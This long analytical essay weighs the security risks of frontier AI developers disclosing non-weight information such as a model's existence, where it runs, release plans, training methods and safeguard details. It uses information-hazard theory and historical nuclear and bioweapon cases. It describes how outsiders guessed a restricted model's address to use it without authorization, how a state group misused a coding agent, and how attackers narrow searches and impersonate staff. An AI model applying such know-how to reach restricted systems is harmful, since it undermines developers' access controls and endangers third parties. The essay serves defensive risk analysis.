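# Security risks from disclosing non-weight information about frontier AI models

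## What non-weight information is and who might use it

Non-weight information is anything a person could know about an AI model, or about the company that built it, other than the model's weights. It includes the model's existence, the date it will go on sale, the computers that run it and the methods used to train it. The term matters most for frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because their developers keep many such facts private and an attacker may find a use for them. These developers guard the weights most closely.

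### Weights and hosted access

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

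Training a frontier model produces a file of weights that is terabytes in size. The research organisation RAND (2024) called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. The thief would need computing power, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the architecture, the layout of the network before training, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

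Customers usually get hosted access to a model rather than its weights. They send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer. This lets the developer charge by the token, watch for misuse and cut people off. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations pay $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, and Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days by default to monitor it for safety. Anthropic offers the same underlying model more broadly as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone download and run these "open-weight" models, and the developer can never recall them.

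A developer may also keep a finished model entirely or mostly to itself, for example because the model is dangerous. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to roughly 50 partners and withheld the model from general sale, because attackers could also use its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Simon Willison, a blogger who was not given access, called the decision "a reasonable trade-off". According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

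Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model internal. A very large model can cost too much to run as a product, and selling access exposes it to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to hold back their biggest model for both reasons and sell cheaper models distilled from it. A model that speeds up AI research is also worth more to its owner if competitors lack it. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

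*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will first use their most advanced AI systems internally. While a system stays inside the company, outsiders cannot try it, and everything they know about it is non-weight information.

### Six classes of information

The simplest class of non-weight information is the fact that a model exists. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the public learned of Claude Mythos in March 2026, before any announcement, from drafts that Anthropic had left in an open data store.

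A developer can disclose what a model can do while revealing almost nothing else about it. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose the models, the broken algorithms or their methods.

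Non-weight information also includes plans for releases, access and events. The stray Anthropic files included a description of a two-day retreat for the heads of European companies at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside. Anthropic's chief executive was to attend, and guests were to try unreleased Claude abilities. Someone hoping to get near an executive or a laptop connected to an unreleased model would find that description more useful than any test score.

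A fourth class is information about where a model runs and who can access it. A handful of people in a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training company. Developers publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that about 50 organisations had access at first, with about 150 more from June.

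The fifth class is software and training methods. The most valuable of these are algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. A spy who learned of this method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but the spy's employer could have used the method to make every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

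The last class is details of safeguards and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document describing a model's abilities and the tests it went through) for Mythos Preview, the company's first card for a model it was not selling.

These classes overlap, and one document often contains information from several of them, but a developer can still decide separately whether to disclose each one. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum on which a company might release the code that runs a model but withhold the weights, or release the weights with little documentation.

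### Four routes out

Any of these facts can leak by accident, through a misconfigured website or an employee's careless remark at a conference. An outsider can steal it. An authorized insider can pass it to someone unauthorized, out of conscience or for money. The developer can also publish it on purpose.

The same fact can get out by any of these routes because it is held in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as an internal document and in the memory of its developers. A thief can copy the code or take the document, and a patient acquaintance can get a developer to talk. Some of the most important ideas in the field are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, unlike a file measured in terabytes. A fact can also get out by more than one route. Mythos became public by accident on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic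 deliberately announced it on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture without the developer disclosing it, from the model's published scores or from its answers and response times.

The way a fact gets out still affects the damage, mainly through who learns it and whether the developer knows they have. A company that publishes a fact chooses when to do so, can redact passages first, and reaches defenders as well as attackers. An accidental leak reaches whoever happens to find it. A thief may keep the fact secret for years without the developer knowing it was stolen. Insider disclosure can resemble an accidental leak or a theft, depending on whether the insider contacts a newspaper or a foreign intelligence officer.

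Developers are not always free to decide what they disclose. Laws in California and New York and a European Union code of practice call for reports that touch on internal AI use, some of them for regulators only. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that such reports cover a model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, on the ground that policymakers and the public otherwise cannot judge the risks of systems they never see. The parts on capabilities and mitigations would also interest attackers, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in deciding what to publish.

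### Who might use it, and for what

An adversary might want to attack the developer, gain access to its model, build a similar model, or attack third parties. One aim often serves another. For example, an adversary might break into the developer's systems to gain access to the model, then use the model to break into a bank.

Hobbyists mostly want access. Information Security Buzz reported that the chat group that reached Mythos Preview was already known for hunting for news of unreleased models, and a member described the motive as playing around. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) found that the group had been using the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Hobbyists like these have little money and no larger plan, but they have enough time to find some facts, such as a guessable web address.

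Criminals want money, so they would mainly want to use the model against other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Details of safeguards would be useful to them because these might help them get past the refusals of a model they can already access. Any information about a developer that would support extortion would also be useful.

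A corporate rival is more likely to want information that helps it build its own models. Training methods are the most obviously useful, but a competitor's release date is also valuable, even to a company that would never hire a hacker.

States may want all four things. Nolan reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a campaign to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, before Anthropic detected the campaign. The group used a product already on sale to attack third parties. A state with its own AI industry also has reason to steal methods, since better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips.

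RAND grades attackers on a five-step scale of budget and skill, but even attackers with few resources could benefit from some non-weight information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use it, unless that person can sell it to someone better equipped. Methods for adjusting a finished model, or for prompting it and connecting it to tools, need fewer resources and could let a small team get more out of a model that anyone can download.

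### Added risk

A disclosure can look alarming and change nothing, because the people one worries about knew already. The quantity that counts is added risk: the harm to expect with the disclosure minus the harm to expect without it, given what adversaries already know or would soon learn. In symbols,

added risk = E[harm | disclosure] − E[harm | no disclosure],

where E stands for the expected, or probability-weighted, amount. Take some invented numbers. Suppose attackers have a 4% chance of breaking into a company this year, a successful break-in would do $1 billion of damage, and a leaked document raises the chance to 5%. The added risk is $10 million, although the total expected harm after the leak is $50 million. If the leak also frightens the company into fixing its defences, and the chance drops to 3%, the added risk is minus $10 million.

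Real disclosures do not come with such figures, but four questions can help assess them: is the fact new to the adversary, can they act on it, how long does it stay useful, and does it help defenders too? These questions come mostly from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Its framework covers only deliberate misuse, so a decision about publication has to separately weigh the benefits of openness for scientific progress and public oversight.

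A disclosure is less novel, and adds less risk, if an adversary might discover the fact independently or get it from other attackers. Researchers often add that somebody else would have published it soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because everyone in a field could use it at once. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Added risk as defined above does take publication by others into account, which is right for judging the effect of one leak, but their objection seems correct for writing a rule that every developer will follow.

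Whether an adversary can act on a disclosure depends on their skill, their resources and how much the disclosure leaves out. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to find it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on the type of information. For a training method, it probably includes second-tier AI companies and ambitious states, while for the location of a server it may include a small group of online enthusiasts.

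Some information also stays useful much longer than other information. A launch date is worthless after the launch, while an address is useful until the developer moves the model. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between how long it takes for a better technique to replace the insight and how long it takes for somebody else to discover it. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

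Whether disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, so publishing the flaw after warning the maker tends to help. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

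Anthropic's two cryptography disclosures of 2026 fall on either side of that line. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described its attacks in detail because they affected no system in use. The weaknesses announced in December were in cryptography that people rely on now. Fixing them means moving to newer standards, which takes time, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own moves in the first half of 2027. The December announcement included the warning, which defenders need in order to start moving, but left out the methods, which would have saved attackers the work of finding them.

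## Theory of how a description can help an attacker

Even without the methods, anyone who read the December announcement learned that there were weaknesses worth looking for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for this kind of risk. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper aims only to catalogue such hazards and does not estimate how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Bostrom thought that the best response is often to do nothing.

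### Bostrom's types

Bostrom classifies hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than that. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to particularly potent ideas or data, even if they are already public.

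His list has three more forms. A template hazard arises when someone can imitate another party's way of working. A signalling hazard arises when the act of communicating reveals something about the sender. An evocation hazard arises when vivid wording provokes a reaction that dry prose would not. The first two are somewhat relevant to AI companies. A competitor can copy how a laboratory organises its research, and a company that restricts access to a model signals that it thinks the model is powerful.

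Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effect. He calls information an enemy hazard if it strengthens someone who means harm, and a competitiveness hazard if it strengthens a rival who is only competing. A leaked training method could be either, depending on whether a foreign intelligence service or another AI company obtains it.

### Five ways a description helps

**Showing that something is possible.** People put more effort into a problem once they know it has a solution. Bostrom gives the atomic bomb as an example. Suppose a state agency is considering a $10 million project with a 5% chance of producing something worth $100 million. The expected return is $5 million, so the agency turns it down. Then a company announces that it has done the same thing. If the agency now estimates a 30% chance of success, the expected return is $30 million and it goes ahead, even though nobody has told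 it how to do the work.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes a small example of this from Anthropic's cryptography research in July. A researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model at first declined because it considered further improvement impossible. After the researcher encouraged it to look for new ideas, it worked for three days with only three more substantive prompts and found an attack. Anthropic then broadened its search and found more. Nobody ran the model again without the encouragement, so this is an anecdote, but it shows how much work can depend on a belief about what is possible.

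It also shows that an attacker still needs money and a model able to do the work. The AES result cost about $100,000 in model use. Someone with neither the money nor such a model gains nothing from knowing that the attack exists.

**Drawing attention to a target.** An adversary has to work out which of the many possible ways to do harm are worth trying. Bostrom calls this a "vast search task" and points out that defenders make it easier when they discuss their worst vulnerabilities in public. Trying to suppress the discussion can draw even more attention to them. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright that Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

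Attackers can now act on a hint quickly. Willison (2026) relayed a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after developers shared a security patch for discussion, a website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated tools were monitoring public code. Whoever sent the probes still needed an unpatched system and a working exploit. Someone who learns only that a company has an unusually strong unreleased model has much more left to do, because they must find the model, work out how to get in and decide what to do with it.

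**Narrowing a search.** Suppose a model sits behind one of 10,000 equally likely web addresses. An attacker who tries them one at a time, without repeats, needs an average of (10,000 + 1) / 2, or about 5,000, tries to find it. If the attacker learns how the company names its servers and uses that to cut the list to 100, the average falls to about 50.

How much this helps depends on how fast the attacker can try addresses and how many tries they get. A script that makes ten tries a second gets through 5,000 in a little over eight minutes, so few attackers would go to much trouble to shorten the list. But if the company blocks any visitor after 20 wrong addresses, the attacker's chance of finding the model before the block is about 0.2% with the long list of 10,000 addresses and about 20% with the short list of 100.

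Neither saving matters if the page at that address asks for a credential, such as a password or digital key, that the attacker cannot get. The chance of success is

P(success) = P(finds the address) × P(has a valid credential, given the address),

and if the second factor is zero, the product is zero even for an attacker who knows the exact address. The second factor is often hard to judge from outside, because an accomplice may be able to supply the credential. The group that guessed the address of Mythos Preview had a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

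A description can help an attacker choose when to act. Bostrom's burglar, for example, knows when the owner will be back as well as where the money is. Timing matters most when opportunities are rare. Suppose a spy can follow an executive on only three days a year, and the executive carries an unreleased model on a laptop on just one day. If the spy picks days at random, the chance of including the right one is 3 in 365, or less than 1%. A leaked schedule raises that to near certainty. The spy still has to get to the place, reach the laptop and defeat its security that day. If the company knows about the leak, it can also make the schedule worthless by changing the date.

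**Making a deception credible.** Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. The trick works because people treat a voice as evidence of who is speaking. They treat inside knowledge in much the same way. A caller who mentions a project's code name and last week's schedule change sounds like a colleague, even if neither fact would be useful on its own.

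The attacker must still reach someone with the power to help, make a plausible request and hope that nobody checks. If employees log in with a physical security key, a caller who persuades one of them to reveal a password may still be unable to log in. Publishing a fact also makes it less useful for impersonating staff. Once a code name has been in the newspapers, knowing it no longer suggests that the caller works for the company, so facts that no other outsider knows are more useful to a thief.

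Bostrom wrote before any of today's frontier models existed, so matching his types to the six classes of non-weight information takes some judgement.

| Class of information | Bostrom's type | Main help to an attacker | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's existence | Idea, attention | A reason to go looking | The model's location and a way in |
| A model's abilities | Idea, attention | Proof that a result is possible | A method, money and a capable model |
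| Plans for releases, access and events | Data | Timing, and details for a false identity | People or tools in place by the date |
| Where a model runs and who has access | Data | Fewer places to search, and names to impersonate | A credential |
| Software and training methods | Data (code), idea (methods), template (ways of working) | Flaws to look for, and a shorter route to a similar model | An exploit, or chips, training data and engineers |
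| Safeguards and test results | Data, attention | Weak points to try first | Access to the model and an attack that works |

A company can limit the harm from some of these disclosures more easily than others. If it has disclosed a server's location or the date of a retreat, it can move the server or postpone the retreat, but a competitor that has learned a training method will still know it.

### An example with a warning in it

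The effect on total harm depends on how many attackers there are and on what defenders do with the same information. In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each have a 2% chance this year of carrying out an attack that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is

20 × 0.02 × $50 million = $20 million.

A company then publishes a description that raises each group's chance to 3% and the expected harm to $30 million. But defenders read it too, and their repairs halve each group's chance to 1.5%, which lowers the expected harm to $15 million. That is $5 million less than before publication, so the added risk is minus $5 million and the company was right to publish.

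This result assumes that the defenders act at once. If their repairs take effect only after six months, the expected harm is $15 million in the first half of the year and $7.5 million in the second, for a total of $22.5 million. Publication then does net harm, at least over that year, as it would with any delay longer than four months. Publicity might also attract more criminals. With 40 groups instead of 20, each with a 1.5% chance, the expected harm returns to $30 million however fast the repairs are.

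### The case against relying on secrecy

Schneier (2004) argued in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. Most security specialists agree, and they call the mistake of relying on secrecy "security by obscurity". Many people's first instinct is nevertheless to publish less. In June 2004, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, for fear that they would give terrorists a "virtual road map".

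*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the objection to relying on secrecy back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a cryptographer who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

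It makes sense to disclose a design and rely entirely on a secret key, because keys are much better secrets than designs. The computer scientist Ed Felten, commenting on *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a Purdue University research centre, noted that one can calculate the odds of guessing a random key but not the odds of guessing a design. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, against 10,000 for the web addresses above. The owner can also replace a leaked key easily, provided that not too much depends on it. Schneier describes a case in which too much did. Thieves in Sydney stole two train keys within hours of each other, and either one could start every train in the metropolitan network.

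Another argument for openness is that it lets more people look for flaws. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design technically makes an attacker's work harder. But they think the indirect harm outweighs this benefit, because outsiders cannot find and report problems and the owner has less reason to fix them. This kind of openness still allows the maker time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

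For a long time this argument rested mainly on the experience of people in the field. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned it into a mathematical model (Sunoo Park also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Hall and Mundahl). In their model, good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs an amount k. The chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on skill and on competition:

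p_i = w(s_i) / Σ_j w(s_j),

where w(s_i) is a weight that rises with hacker i's skill, and the sum covers everyone examining the same system. A hacker for whom a flaw is worth V will choose the closed system if

V × (p_closed − p_open) > k.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that examining the closed system costs $15,000 but a hacker's chance of winning there is 30 percentage points higher because it is less crowded. A criminal who could make $100,000 from a flaw values the better odds at $30,000 and examines the closed system. An honest researcher who would get $20,000 in bounties and reputation values them at $6,000 and examines the open system instead. As a result, fewer people examine the closed system, and a larger share of them are criminals.

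Park and Park prove that bad hackers are more likely to win a closed system than an open one if there are enough hackers and the bad ones are more likely to have very large rewards at stake. In the simplest version, with two hackers and two systems, the guarantee fails if examining the closed system costs more than half of what a flaw is worth to a criminal, because both hackers may then choose not to examine it. The results also assume that at least some good hackers can examine the open system for free.

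All this applies best to software and safeguards, because it concerns flaws that a stranger can find and an owner can repair. The date of a retreat contains no such flaw. For a server's location, Kerckhoffs's principle and the search example both imply that the owner should require a credential, which makes it matter much less who learns the address.

### What secrecy can still buy

In a CERIAS essay, Gene Spafford takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s, and he thinks people now misuse it. Obscurity makes an attacker do more work, and the probing needed to get past it can reveal the attacker. Most systems in use contain flaws that no attacker has found yet, and in that sense obscurity already protects them. Spafford objects to owners who make secrecy their main protection or expect it to last indefinitely.

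How long secrecy protects a system depends largely on how often an attacker can try. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and finds that secrecy works best against a first attack. An army can hide its land mines because the enemy suffers heavy losses in finding them, whereas a hacker can probe a copy of a popular program thousands of times, with little effort or risk, and learn from each failure.

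Swire's distinction is useful for AI companies because they have secrets of both kinds. Millions of people can send requests to a hosted model, so attackers can probe its safeguards repeatedly, much as they probe mass-market software, although the developer can close suspicious accounts. An executive retreat happens only once, so keeping its date and place secret is a reasonable precaution, and publishing them would bring little help from outsiders.

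Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, challenged Kerckhoffs's principle more directly. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power, but also that they will find any algorithm that can break a system. Pavlovic asked why their ability to reason and program should be assumed to be unlimited. The question had considerable force in 2011, but coding agents have since weakened it, because an attacker who programs poorly can now pay to use an agent that programs well.

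The same agents have led some developers to hide more. In April 2026 Cal.com, a scheduling platform, closed its source code. OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026) recorded that the company gave AI systems such as Claude Mythos as the reason. Cal.com described this as an imperfect way to protect customers' data. FOSS Force (2026), an open-source news site, replied that this was security through obscurity, which had not worked well in the past and would not work now.

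Park and Park expect AI to strengthen the case for openness. AI could make flaws easier to exploit, which raises the rewards for bad hackers, and it has produced more reports than maintainers can handle, which makes reporting less satisfying for good ones. But that backlog is also a problem for their argument. In their model, a system is safer when a good hacker finds the flaw first, regardless of what happens next. If the report sits unread for months, the public has gained little. Nobody has settled the question with data, partly because researchers can't observe how an open system would have fared if it had been closed.

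Secrecy may protect training methods for only a limited time, even without a determined spy. Bostrom suggests that leaks could become more frequent as a country's technological lead grows, and that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. This is speculation about military research, but rivals also have more reason to steal from an AI laboratory or hire its staff when it has a large lead.

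Outsiders also have to consider that a company may want secrecy for competitive reasons, not just for security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's article, treats the two motives separately because a trade secret can be valuable to its owner even if keeping it secret protects no one else.

### When publishing AI research helps attackers more

The debate over publishing AI research began with terms from software security. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which means warning a software maker about a flaw before announcing it. Critics also used arguments from software security. A University of Washington team published the code for Grover,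 a model designed to generate fake news, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders need to understand the attack, and that secrecy is not an effective defense. Two master's students at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly in answer to these arguments. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than software. For example, people cannot easily stop recognising their colleagues by voice, and they would lose something if they did. Some knowledge, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, also by its nature helps an attacker far more than a defender.

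Advocates of publication hoped that a model that generates fake text would also help detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can use a detector too. When Grover's developers discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many such articles. Even a good detector of fake voices might require someone to monitor telephone calls, and might raise false alarms about ordinary conversations.

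The Grover team's claim that malicious actors can build their own model is true of some of them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Publishing code helps those who could not write it from a description, and publishing weights helps those who cannot afford the training. How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they could do without it. A large technology company may well have discovered a defensive idea on its own, in which case publishing the idea helps the company little.

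Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than with computer security research. They argue by comparing fields, and had no data on how often anyone misused a published result. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that openness helps, but a developer cannot use it to decide what to do with a particular document.

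They also had research papers in mind, which are rather different from statements about what a model can do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) highlights a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system, and 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two from Anthropic's previous flagship model.

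By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, such a statement should help attackers very little. Anyone can understand it, but it contains almost nothing they could apply, since the number 181 doesn't explain how to break into Firefox. Attackers may also have had much of the ability already. The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) reported that independent researchers soon used existing AI systems to find the same holes. That may overstate what attackers could have done beforehand, since a hole is easier to find when one knows which program to search.

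Defenders could do more with the announcement, especially the organisations with access, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. Everyone else was warned of the threat but could not examine it. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained to The Star that independent experts could not test the model and so could not fully understand its strengths and weaknesses. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, wanted Anthropic to release it.

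Shevlane and Dafoe count "sounding the alarm" among the ways that publication helps defenders, but their list for attackers has no equivalent. Even if a capability claim teaches attackers no technique, it may lead them to decide that old software is worth searching again or that Anthropic is worth breaking into. Bostrom's idea and attention hazards cover this effect, so an assessment of a capability claim needs both frameworks. The effect is probably largest for a state or company that already has a strong model and the money to run it for a long time, because it can begin its own search the day the claim is published.

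## Historical evidence on what adversaries learn from disclosures

### Nuclear weapons

After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, physicists in several countries saw that it might make a bomb possible, and at first they published freely. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a paper on calculating critical mass (the amount of material needed for a chain reaction) that reached the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway described in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) how two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They stressed how important the paper had been to them. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish it.

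The German invasion of 1941 halted the Soviet work, and by then the British and Americans had stopped publishing. In November 1940 Peter Blackett, a British government adviser, sent the Royal Society four papers on uranium fission that had not been published because they were secret. According to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007), he had forgotten about them for some months.

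Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, kept looking for new research on uranium while he was at the front. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts that he found no new articles where there had once been many, and concluded that foreign governments had classified the work and were building a bomb. He wrote to leading scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

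Flerov was right, but his letter may have changed little. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence already had a better source, the MAUD Report, in which a British committee had found a bomb feasible. Holloway dates its arrival in Moscow to October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Nobody acted on it at first, because the German army was approaching the city and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after more intelligence about German work arrived. Another review of the book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, in early 1942. The letters are therefore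 only weak evidence that silence started the Soviet programme, though they are good evidence that an expert can learn from it.

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States Army took the opposite course and released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained in outline which methods of making bomb material had worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to keep the technical details secret but thought others could easily piece the outline together from newspapers. Critics replied that the outline was the more useful part, since anyone who followed it would find the details along the way.

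The Soviet government quickly published a translation of the Smyth Report, the official 1945 American account of the atomic bomb project. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the translation with the originals and found that it included a sentence the Americans had cut from their second edition. The sentence revealed that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium plant. The British edition had also kept it, so the translators could have included it without noticing the cut, but the Soviet project certainly had the information. It is unknown whether this saved Soviet engineers any trouble, and they still had to close their first plutonium production reactor for a year.

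Espionage mattered far more for the design of the bomb itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He also reported a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have measured, because they had no samples. This property meant the bomb needed implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The Smyth Report left out implosion. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the design Fuchs had described.

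The Smyth Report probably helped more with the overall plan. Peierls credited both secret and public information, including the report, with helping Soviet scientists choose among the possible methods. Because the report was published, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, could also let any engineer read it. He could not reveal where his intelligence from spies came from, and many of his colleagues assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems.

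Nobody knows how many months the report saved. The Federation of American Scientists relayed estimates that espionage saved about two years. Even that figure is hard to test, because the Soviet project also lacked uranium. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where to get enough, and Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, many of them miners.

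The bombing of Hiroshima had a larger and better documented effect than either Flerov's letter or the Smyth Report. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. He already knew that a bomb could work. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) noted in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* that Soviet spies had kept Moscow well informed about the secret test in New Mexico that July. But Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, and that fear would have driven him to build a bomb even if he had learned nothing technical from the bombing.

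The Soviet hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because spies contributed much less to it than to the atomic bomb. Fuchs reported on one early meeting, but the ideas discussed there proved misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet scientists still tested a 1.6-megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American test of that kind. The gap for the first atomic bomb, with Fuchs's help, had been four years. This suggests that a strong rival can catch up quickly without a stolen design. It does not show that espionage was useless, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union already had experienced laboratories and a supply of uranium.

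### Biological weapons

Attackers rarely write down what gave them an idea, but Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, did so in a message of 15 April 1999 to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef. After the American bombing of Kabul in late 2001, a Wall Street Journal reporter bought computers that had apparently belonged to the group, and the message was among the files on one of them, a desktop. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* relayed that the newspaper had paid a looter $1,100 for the desktop and that US officials had confirmed its files as authentic.

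*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". American warnings, in his account, had kept stressing how little it took to make such weapons. This is almost exactly what Bostrom means by an attention hazard.

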